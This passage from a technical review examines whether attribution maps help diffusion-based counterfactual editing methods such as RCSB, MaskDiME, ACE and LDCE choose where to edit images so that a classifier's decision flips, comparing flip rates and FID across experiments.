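They also chose an inpainting model trained on the same photographs as the classifier. A general image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of pictures, might flip the decision by adding features absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier's response to such features would reveal little about what it had learned.

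Most of the experiments used ResNet50 and three pairs of ImageNet classes: zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), cheetah and cougar, and Egyptian cat and Persian cat. For each pair, the program edited about 2,000 correctly classified training photographs, turning images of each class into the other. The flip rate is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

With regions covering 10% of the image, RCSB flipped 94.7% of the zebra and sorrel images. DVCE, an earlier method that can edit anywhere in the image, flipped 57.8%. DVCE is free to make any edit that RCSB can, so the difference must come from how the two methods search for an edit. A flip rate therefore depends on the editing program as well as the region. Three other inpainting models, adapted to use the same guidance and kind of region, flipped between 96% and 100% of the images on all three pairs.

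RCSB's images also scored much better on realism. The usual measure, FID, compares the averages and covariances of the features that a separate network computes for two sets of images. A lower value means the sets are more similar. On zebra and sorrel images, the FID between edits and originals was 8.0 for RCSB and 33.1 for DVCE. Part of this gap arises because RCSB leaves 90% of the pixels unchanged, and unedited images would score a perfect 0. RCSB still scored better on a stricter version that avoids comparing an edited image with its own original, with 16.2 against 43.9 for DVCE.

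### Eleven attribution methods compared

To choose a default attribution method, Sobieski and colleagues ran RCSB on the zebra and sorrel images with regions from 11 methods. Every region covered 20% of the image, and all other settings stayed the same.

| Attribution method | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 98.4% | 15.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 97.9% | 9.2 |
| Gradient times input | 97.8% | 9.0 |
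| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 9.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | 97.4% | 10.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.5% | 13.8 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96.1% | 15.1 |
| LRP | 93.6% | 7.5 |
| LIME | 88.4% | 12.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.1% | 14.1 |
| Occlusion | 86.0% | 13.9 |

The two columns rank the methods differently. The plain gradient has the highest flip rate and the worst FID, while LRP has the best FID and only the eighth-highest flip rate. Neither column measures only the quality of the map. A low FID can mean that the program filled the region realistically, or just that it changed little.

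Sobieski and colleagues chose integrated gradients because they considered its results the most balanced. In their experiments, DeepLIFT and gradient times input did better on all five reported measures, but only by tiny margins. With about 2,000 images, a difference of half a percentage point in the flip rate could easily be due to chance.

Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, yet editing the regions it selected still flipped the model's prediction on 96.5% of the images, within one percentage point of the rate for integrated gradients. A map of the animal's visible edges seems to be enough for choosing where to edit.

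LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion, the three methods with the lowest flip rates, all produce coarse maps. Their flip rates may be low because the maps mark less important places, or because they select compact regions. A detailed map divided into 4-pixel cells instead gives small pieces spread over the animal, which may let the editing program alter more features at once, such as stripes on the legs and the neck. Scattered holes distort removal tests in a similar way. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

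### Regions that owe nothing to the map

Sobieski and colleagues also tried regions chosen without using the classifier. They assigned freeform masks, which look like thick brush strokes, to photographs at random. For object masks, they used a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names, with prompts such as "zebra" and "horse".

| Edit region | Share of the image | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
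|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random freeform mask | 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Random freeform mask | 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Outline of the animal | up to 40% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The attribution regions did better than the random ones in every comparison. On zebra and sorrel images, 2.6% of edits failed with a 20% attribution region, compared with 12.4% with a random mask of 10–20%. The guidance scale and the amount of noise were the same, but the attribution region always covered 20%, the most that the random mask could cover.

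An additional run, in which attribution regions covered 15% of the image, gives a rough idea of how much area matters. Its flip rate was 94.8%, but it used larger cells and a stronger guidance scale (2 instead of 1.5), so it isn't an exact match either. It suggests that the advantage over random masks of similar size is closer to 7 points than 10, and perhaps even smaller. The results for 10% attribution regions can't confirm this because they used a guidance scale of 3.

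Random brush-stroke masks also did about as well as some attribution maps. They flipped 87.6% of the zebra and sorrel images, while Grad-CAM flipped 87.1% and occlusion 86.0% in the comparison of 11 methods, which used the same guidance settings. The Grad-CAM and occlusion masks covered at least as much area as the random ones. The brush strokes may have done well because a long stroke crosses more of the animal than a compact patch does.

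Editing inside the outlines of the animals, which were made without the classifier, flipped the label of about 99% of images. These edits used less noise (τ = 0.4), and Sobieski and colleagues left out photographs where the outline covered more than 40% of the image, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, someone who only wants the label to change hardly needs an attribution map if a program can outline the object.

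### What a flip can prove

A successful flip proves that putting some new content in the region, combined with the rest of the photograph, is enough to make the classifier choose the target class, but the region may not have driven the original decision.

The two-region husky example shows the difference. The husky logit is still min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, but the shih-tzu logit is now G = 0.5a + 2g, where g is the evidence for a shih-tzu in a patch of grass. In the original photograph g is 0, so the model outputs "husky", with a logit of 1 against 0.5 for "shih-tzu". If the program paints a small shih-tzu on the grass, g becomes 1 and the shih-tzu logit rises to 2.5. The output changes to "shih-tzu", although the grass contributed nothing to the husky logit and a faithful map for "husky" would give it 0.

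In a similar example from Sobieski and colleagues, a photograph shows both a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labels it "volcano". They edited only the seashore, and the label changed to "seashore" once the water turned a lighter blue and shapes like stones appeared. The edit shows which features move this classifier toward "seashore", but it does not show that the water was the reason for the original "volcano" label.

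A failed flip is even weaker evidence, because there may be no content for the region that would change the decision, or the program may have failed to find it. DVCE's lower flip rate on whole images illustrates the second possibility.

The size of the edited region complicates every comparison, because any change possible in a small region is also possible in a larger one that contains it. A perfect editing program would never do worse with the larger region, and it could always flip the model's output if it could edit the whole image. A high flip rate with large regions is therefore weak evidence that the map used to choose them is accurate.

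*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* contains a theorem that helps to explain why random regions work so well. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) edit only the locations where a class activation map of the original class exceeds a threshold, and set the gradient for the target class to zero everywhere else. They prove that the restricted gradient always points less than 90 degrees away from the full one, so a small enough step along it still moves the classifier towards the target class. For example, if the full gradient is (3, 4) and the region contains only the first component, the restricted gradient is (3, 0), about 53 degrees away.

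The proof works for any region where the gradient isn't zero throughout, including a random one, so the program can nearly always make some progress. It doesn't show that the map has found a good region, or that small steps will add up to a flip.

Their method also relies on a version of Stable Diffusion that receives the name of the target class as text. The generator can therefore add features of a Persian cat that it learned in its own training, and some of these may be unrelated to how the classifier recognises one. Sobieski and colleagues' concern about general image generators applies here.

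### What the region extraction leaves out

Because RCSB ignores signs, a region that counts strongly against "husky" ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. This may do little harm for editing, since the program can flip the decision by either replacing evidence for the husky or strengthening evidence against it. But users cannot assume that the resulting region is the part of the image that made the classifier predict "husky".

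The map for the predicted class also does not depend on the target class. For a photograph of a jay, it highlights the same region whether the user wants to change the jay into a bulbul or a goldfish. This probably matters little for zebras and sorrels, whose coats differ all over, but it matters more when two classes differ in only one detail. Luu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two breeds of cat whose maps both highlight the area around the face. They still use the map of the original class, reasoning that the features most important to that class are the ones to replace.

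A map of the difference between the two logits would take the target into account, as would SCOUT's product of maps. The comparison of 11 methods includes neither, so it can't show whether a contrastive map would choose better regions.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) raise a different objection in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*: regions chosen from attribution maps alone may not fit the meaning of the image. They multiply the map by an outline of the object. *MaskDiME* instead adapts the region while generating the image.

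### What a fair test would need

The impossibility theorems rule out a general guarantee that a complete and linear map predicts the effect of an edit, so whether maps choose good edit regions is a question for experiments. A fair one would hold the editing program and its settings fixed and vary only the region:

- All regions would have the same area and a similar shape. One way to get suitable random regions is to swap the attribution regions between photographs, which preserves their size and scatter but breaks their connection to the image.
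- The lowest-ranked cells would serve as a second control. If they flip the decision as often as the highest-ranked ones, the ranking is useless for this purpose.
- The regions would be small enough for many edits to fail. When nearly every edit succeeds, as with cheetahs and cougars, good and bad regions get almost the same score. Recording the smallest area that allows a flip would avoid this problem.
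- The test would cover several classifiers, since the best attribution method can differ between them.

In 2025, Sobieski and colleagues added an experiment close to the second control, using lower-ranked pixels. They set the highest absolute attributions to zero before adding up the cells, then chose the top 10% of the image. The area and all other settings stayed the same.

| Attributions that counted in choosing the region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
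|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest 90% | 91.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 70% | 85.7% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Lowest 50% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Lowest 30% | 79.2% | 95.7% | 94.2% |

This is the best evidence that the map helps. Flip rates fell on all three pairs as the program ignored more of the high attributions, except for a small rise at the end. On zebra and sorrel images, the share of failed edits rose from 5.3% to 20.8%. The table also shows that the choice of region matters little to a strong editing program. With regions chosen from the lowest 30% of attributions, the program still flipped about four in five of the zebra and sorrel images and well over nine in ten of the others.

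These regions were not the lowest-ranked ones, however. The program still picked the cells with the largest remaining sums, so it favoured pixels just below the cutoff. A selected cell could also contain pixels with high attributions, which the program counted as zero when ranking cells but could still edit. The lowest-ranked cells might do worse. The experiment also didn't include random regions of the same area, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the top-ranked regions being better than random and how much from the lower-ranked ones being worse.

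The same 2025 additions apply RCSB to nine other classifiers, using 10% regions on zebra and sorrel images. RCSB flipped the predictions of eight classifiers in 83.6% to 100% of cases, but those of the ninth, a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes, in only 36.2%. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that their settings, which they didn't adjust for each classifier, suited this one badly. Another possibility is that some flips of ordinary classifiers depend on faint patterns that a more resistant network ignores. Those flips would then partly be adversarial changes inside a realistic fill. Comparing attribution regions with random ones on both kinds of network would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment used only attribution regions.

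Later work has mostly focused on better ways to choose and fill the region. No test seems to have all four features yet.

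## Choosing where to edit by search or during generation

An editing program can use an attribution map to choose a region before it starts editing. Other methods try replacements and keep those that work, or determine the region while a generator edits the image. A map is worth computing only if it finds better regions than these methods, or finds them faster. Several of these methods also contain an attribution map, so comparing them doesn't fully separate methods that use maps from those that don't.

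### Swapping cells between two photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with a photograph I and a second photograph I′ that the network assigns to the target class. They split the network in two. The first part, f, turns an image into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers, and the second part, g, turns the grid into class probabilities. The aim is to replace as few cells of f(I) as possible with cells of f(I′):

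minimise Σ_i a_i, subject to g assigning the target class to (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a_i is 1 if cell i is replaced and 0 otherwise, and P rearranges the cells of the second photograph so that any cell can go in any position.

Checking every combination of swaps would take too long, so the program works greedily. It tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that raises the target's log-probability most, and repeats until the class changes. A grid of 7 by 7 cells has 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs. ResNet-50 typically needs 3.5 swaps per bird photograph, so the search runs g, which contains only the last layers, about 8,400 times. A faster version allows fractional values in a and P and finds them by gradient descent. On bird photographs, it chose the same swap as the full search about 80% of the time.

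The search measures how each replacement affects the model, so the impossibility theorems don't apply to it. It can still miss evidence that appears in two regions. In the two-region husky example, suppose the shih-tzu logit is fixed at 0.5 and a swap sets a region's evidence to 0. Replacing only the face or only the coat looks no better than replacing a patch of grass, although replacing both would change the predicted class.

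Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because the explanations come directly from the network. That is true of g, but the search never runs the whole network on a photograph of the first bird with the second bird's beak. There may be no photograph that would produce the mixed grid, and each cell also depends on pixels outside its own square.

The search can also replace a wing with a head. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, discourage this by choosing the swap with the highest value of

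log p(target) + λ log(similarity), with λ = 0.4

A separate network, trained without labels, estimates how likely the two cells are to show the same part. The method also draws on several photographs of the target class. With 20 of them, each swap would have 48,020 pairs to try, so the program first scores the pairs by similarity, which takes little computation, and runs g only on the most similar 10%. Vandenhende and colleagues report that this makes the search about ten times faster than a competing method.

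Allowing only swaps between matching parts makes the explanations easier to read, but not more faithful. If putting a head where the wing was changes the predicted class, that is a fact about the classifier, which may respond to a beak anywhere on the bird. A user who sees only matching swaps won't learn this.

### What a map adds to the search

WSAE-Net, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025, reintroduces an attribution map into the search. It computes a LayerCAM map for the predicted class and uses a segmentation program's outline of the animal to set values outside it to zero. It rescales the remaining values to sum to 1 and keeps the highest-ranked cells until their total reaches about 0.5. The search then tries only those cells, paired with cells inside the other animal's outline.

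The table shows their results for ResNet-50. A search normally runs until the class changes, so the number of swaps is more informative here than a flip rate.

| Method | Swaps needed, birds | Swapped cells on a marked body part, birds | Swapped cells on the same body part, birds | Swaps needed, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 3.5 | 50.9% | 6.8% | 4.3 |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 3.2 | 60.3% | 30.2% | 4.8 |
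| WSAE-Net | 3.0 | 61.9% | 29.1% | 4.2 |

The two middle columns measure plausibility, since people marked the body parts. The number of swaps falls only slightly, and only part of that drop comes from the map. On the bird photographs, adding the map without the outline lowered the average from 3.2 to 2.9 swaps for the search by Vandenhende and colleagues, but left the older search at 3.5.

The map seems more useful for saving time. Keeping only the cells that carry half of the total weight cut the time per photograph from 6.1 to 2.4 seconds, and the search still changed the class of all 4,407 photographs. A limit of 0.1 was too strict, because the search then succeeded on only 2,413. The size of the saving is uncertain because a second set of results gives 10.8 seconds, rather than 6.1, for what should be the same unrestricted search.

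Zhang and colleagues also compared the searches with SCOUT, which picks regions from attribution maps alone. For the first swap on bird photographs, SCOUT's regions fell on a marked body part in 43.0% of cases with ResNet-50, compared with 61.4% for the search by Goyal and colleagues. With VGG-16, the results were nearly equal, at 68.1% for SCOUT and 67.8% for the search.

### Searching for the region to fill in

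Chang and colleagues searched over regions instead of replacements in a paper from 2018. A generative model fills each candidate region from the pixels around it, and the program looks for a small region whose filling lowers the original class's score as much as possible:

minimise (score of the original class after filling) + λ × (size of the region)

The search takes a lot of computation because every step needs new fills and new runs of the classifier. Chang and colleagues reported more compact maps with fewer artefacts than they got by filling with blur or noise. Their method has no target class, as Goyal and colleagues point out, and its output is an attribution map. The map also depends on what the generator tends to fill in. If the generator fills a hole in a husky's face with another husky's face, the classifier's score barely changes, and the face looks unimportant.

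### Letting a first edit define the mask

Most recent editing programs use a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images. Like RCSB, these programs add noise to the photograph and then remove it in small steps guided by the classifier's gradient. Each step requires a clean version of the image for the classifier to score.

DiME, from 2022, gets the clean version by running the rest of the denoising at each step. With 60 steps, one edit takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. DiME has no mask, so it can change any part of the picture.

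ACE (2023) first edits the image to find the region to change. It follows the classifier's gradient towards the target class and uses a diffusion model to keep the changes realistic. It compares the result with the original photograph, turns the pixels that changed most into a mask, and inpaints inside that mask. FastDiME (2024) estimates the clean image in a single step and uses a mask of pixel differences to restrict the edit during sampling.

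These masks don't need an attribution map, but they measure how much each pixel changed, not how much the change affected the classifier's output. Suppose a first edit darkens a dog's coat by 0.3 and alters its eyes by 0.05, but the classifier responds only to the eyes. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the darker coat and restores the original eyes.

### MaskDiME step by step

MaskDiME (2026) replaces the pixel difference with the classifier's gradient. It keeps two versions of the image, a noisy one and a clean estimate, and gives each its own mask:

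1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200. The first clean estimate is the photograph itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss for the target class with respect to the clean estimate. Take absolute values and average them over the colour channels, which gives one number per pixel.
3. Put the top k% of pixels into the mask for the noisy image, and a fraction ρ of those, again the highest, into the mask for the clean estimate. Enlarge both masks slightly.
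4. Inside the first mask, remove some noise while following the gradient towards the target class and staying close to the photograph. Outside it, put back the photograph with the amount of noise that suits this step.
5. Estimate the clean image in one step, and paste the estimate into the photograph inside the second mask.
6. Return to step 2 with the new clean estimate, and repeat until no noise remains.

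The value of k is 5% for smiles and 10% for everything else, and ρ is 0.5 except for one dataset, where it is 0.25. The second mask is smaller because the classifier's gradient weakens as the image approaches the target class, and the terms that keep the image close to the photograph would otherwise outweigh it.

The signal in step 2 is a gradient attribution, although *MaskDiME* contrasts its method with "attribution-based methods" such as integrated gradients. The first mask is the plain gradient map of the photograph for the target class, thresholded. Later masks are gradient maps of the partly edited image. These maps depend on the target class, unlike the maps that RCSB uses.

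Step 4 restores everything outside the current mask, so the finished image differs from the photograph only inside the last mask. That mask can be much larger than k suggests, because step 3 enlarges it with a kernel of size 5, which can turn an isolated pixel into a 5-by-5 square. If the top 10% of pixels were scattered at random, the enlarged mask would cover about 93% of the image. Gradients are rarely that scattered, but *MaskDiME* acknowledges that on ImageNet they are noisy enough to misplace the mask.

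The method needs no training of its own, and the five datasets cover quite different images:

| Dataset | Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, small face photographs | Smile, age | 100%, 100% |
| CelebA-HQ, larger face photographs | Smile, age | 99.4%, 99.6% |
| BDD100K, street scenes | Drive on or slow down | 100% |
| BDD-OIA, street scenes | Drive on or slow down | 100% |
| ImageNet, three pairs of animals | One animal to the other | 99.7%, 100%, 100% |

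MaskDiME is reported to run more than 30 times faster than the baseline, DiME, on 1,000 CelebA faces. Most of this speedup comes from the one-step estimate, since replacing 1,830 denoising steps with about 60 would by itself give a factor of 30. MaskDiME was 2.5 times faster than FastDiME, which also uses the one-step estimate.

An experiment on CelebA smiles shows what the mask contributes. The guidance strength is the factor that multiplies the gradient in step 4.

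| Version | Flip rate | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, guidance strength 1 | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| No mask, guidance strength 8 | 100% | 15.94 |
| Fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| Updated masks, both the same size | 100% | 0.71 |
| Updated masks, smaller one for the clean estimate | 100% | 0.71 |

The mask did not raise the flip rate, which was already 100% with strong enough guidance. It did improve the FID, partly because a masked edit leaves most pixels untouched. The experiment did not compare this mask with a random mask or a mask of pixel differences, so it can't show whether the gradient found the right pixels or whether any small region that changed in the edit would have worked as well.

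### Editing named concepts

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let the user choose what to change instead of where. Their method, C-VCE, builds a layer into the generator that predicts named concepts such as "smiling" or "young". To make a counterfactual, the user flips a concept from 0 to 1, and the generator produces an image to match. It strengthens the effect by exaggerating the difference between its prediction with the new concepts, c′, and its prediction without them:

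ε = (1 + w) ε(c′) − w ε(no intervention), with w = 3

C-VCE confines the edit with another gradient mask, although in principle the concept alone could determine the affected region. At each step, it computes the gradient of the concept's predicted probability with respect to a clean estimate, divides it by the largest absolute value, and allows changes where the result exceeds 0.1. As written, this rule excludes negative gradients, even though they mark places where lowering the value would raise the probability.

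On CelebA, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9%, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. C-VCE's edits stayed closer to the originals, with a 31% lower average absolute pixel difference. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images, compared with 3.8% for the DVCE version.

When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA, their method's flip rate dropped to 1.3%, compared with 74.8% for the baseline. They present this as faithfulness to the data. It makes the images more believable, but it is a drawback for anyone testing whether a classifier would respond to a beard on a woman's face, because the generator does not produce the image needed for the test.

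It is also unclear which model's decision the edit explains. In the abstract, the classifier is part of the generator, but in the method overview, the mask's gradients come from an external classifier. If they come from the generator's own concept layer, the region shows what that layer relies on, which may differ from what a separate classifier uses.

### Masks from a text-guided generator

Text-guided editing programs can locate an edit without consulting a classifier at all. DiffEdit, from 2022, is the best-known example. To turn a horse into a zebra, it adds noise to the photograph and has the generator predict that noise twice, once with the caption "horse" and once with "zebra". The two predictions differ most where the captions call for different content. The program averages the size of the difference over several draws of noise and applies a threshold:

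mask = 1 where the average of |ε(x_t, "zebra") − ε(x_t, "horse")| is above the threshold, and 0 elsewhere

Here x_t is the noisy photograph and ε is the generator's prediction. No classifier appears in the formula, so the mask is the same for every classifier. It shows where the generator would change the image. If a classifier tells huskies from other dogs by the snow, a mask for "husky" and "shih-tzu" will probably still mark the dog. But such a mask might work well for flipping decisions, since the animal outlines that Sobieski and colleagues tested did, and those were also made without using the classifier.

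*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) uses the generator's predictions to filter the classifier's gradient. The method, LDCE, works on a compressed version of the image. At every location, it measures the angle between the classifier's gradient and the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the target class, then sets the gradient to zero where the angle is too large. For example, if the generator's difference is (1, 1) and the limit is 60 degrees, LDCE keeps a gradient of (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away, but sets a gradient of (−1, 0) to zero because it is 135 degrees away.

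This filter removes classifier gradients that don't correspond to anything the generator associates with the class. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the filter lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1% and improved FID from 21.7 to 14.0. Some of the lost flips may have been adversarial changes, but the filter would also discard a real shortcut, such as a watermark, that the generator doesn't associate with the class. The generator can still alter areas where the gradient is zero, so the filter is not strictly a mask.

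Farid and colleagues also used LDCE to find errors without computing an attribution map for the user. ResNet-50 had misclassified some images of young bald eagles, and editing these towards "bald eagle" suggested that it made the errors because young birds don't have white heads yet. To test this, they collected 50 photographs from the internet, and ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of them. Retraining its last layer on half of the photographs reduced the errors on the other half. Testing the hypothesis on new photographs gives better evidence than changing the network's predictions by editing the original ones, however many predictions change.

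### Comparing the methods

The flip rates and sFID values below are for ImageNet's zebra and sorrel images, classified by ResNet-50. sFID is the stricter of the two FID measures reported for RCSB.

| Method | What sets the region | Uses an attribution map | Keeps the rest fixed | Flip rate | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell search | Effect of each swap on the target class | No | Yes, but only in the grid of features | – | – |
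| WSAE-Net | LayerCAM and an outline, then search | Yes | Yes, but only in the grid of features | – | – |
| ACE, better of two versions | Difference from a first edit | No | Yes | 81.0% | 98.4 |
| FastDiME | Difference from the photograph, while sampling | No | Yes | 14.0% | 103.5 |
| LDCE, class version | Agreement between classifier and generator | Uses the gradient as a filter | No | 88.0% | 107.2 |
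| RCSB | Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | 94.7% | 16.2 |
| MaskDiME | Gradient, updated at every step | Yes | Yes | 99.7% | 39.7 |
| C-VCE | A named concept and a gradient mask | Yes | Approximately | Faces only | Faces only |
| DiffEdit | Difference between two captions | No | Yes | – | – |

These results don't justify crediting attribution maps, even though the two methods with the best flip rates use them, as do the two with the best sFID. *MaskDiME* took the other methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. FID and sFID depend on the number of images and tend to be higher for small samples, so comparing an sFID of 98 from one paper with 16 from another may exaggerate the difference. The sFID that Oueslati and colleagues report is not comparable with either value, because they describe it as a comparison of local windows.

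Running times are just as hard to compare. On one graphics card, Farid and colleagues measured 39 seconds per image for the text version of LDCE, 52 for DVCE and 184 for ACE. Zhang and colleagues report about 2 seconds for a cell search, but they used a different card and the search doesn't produce an edited image. MaskDiME's timings come from a third card and much smaller images.

The gap on ImageNet between FastDiME's flip rate of 14.0% and MaskDiME's 99.7% may be due more to guidance strength than to the choice of region, although it looks like the clearest case for a gradient mask over a mask of pixel differences. MaskDiME's developers tuned its guidance strength for ImageNet, whereas the FastDiME result comes from Sobieski and colleagues. On faces, raising MaskDiME's guidance strength from 1 to 8 increased the flip rate from 55.2% to 100% without any mask.
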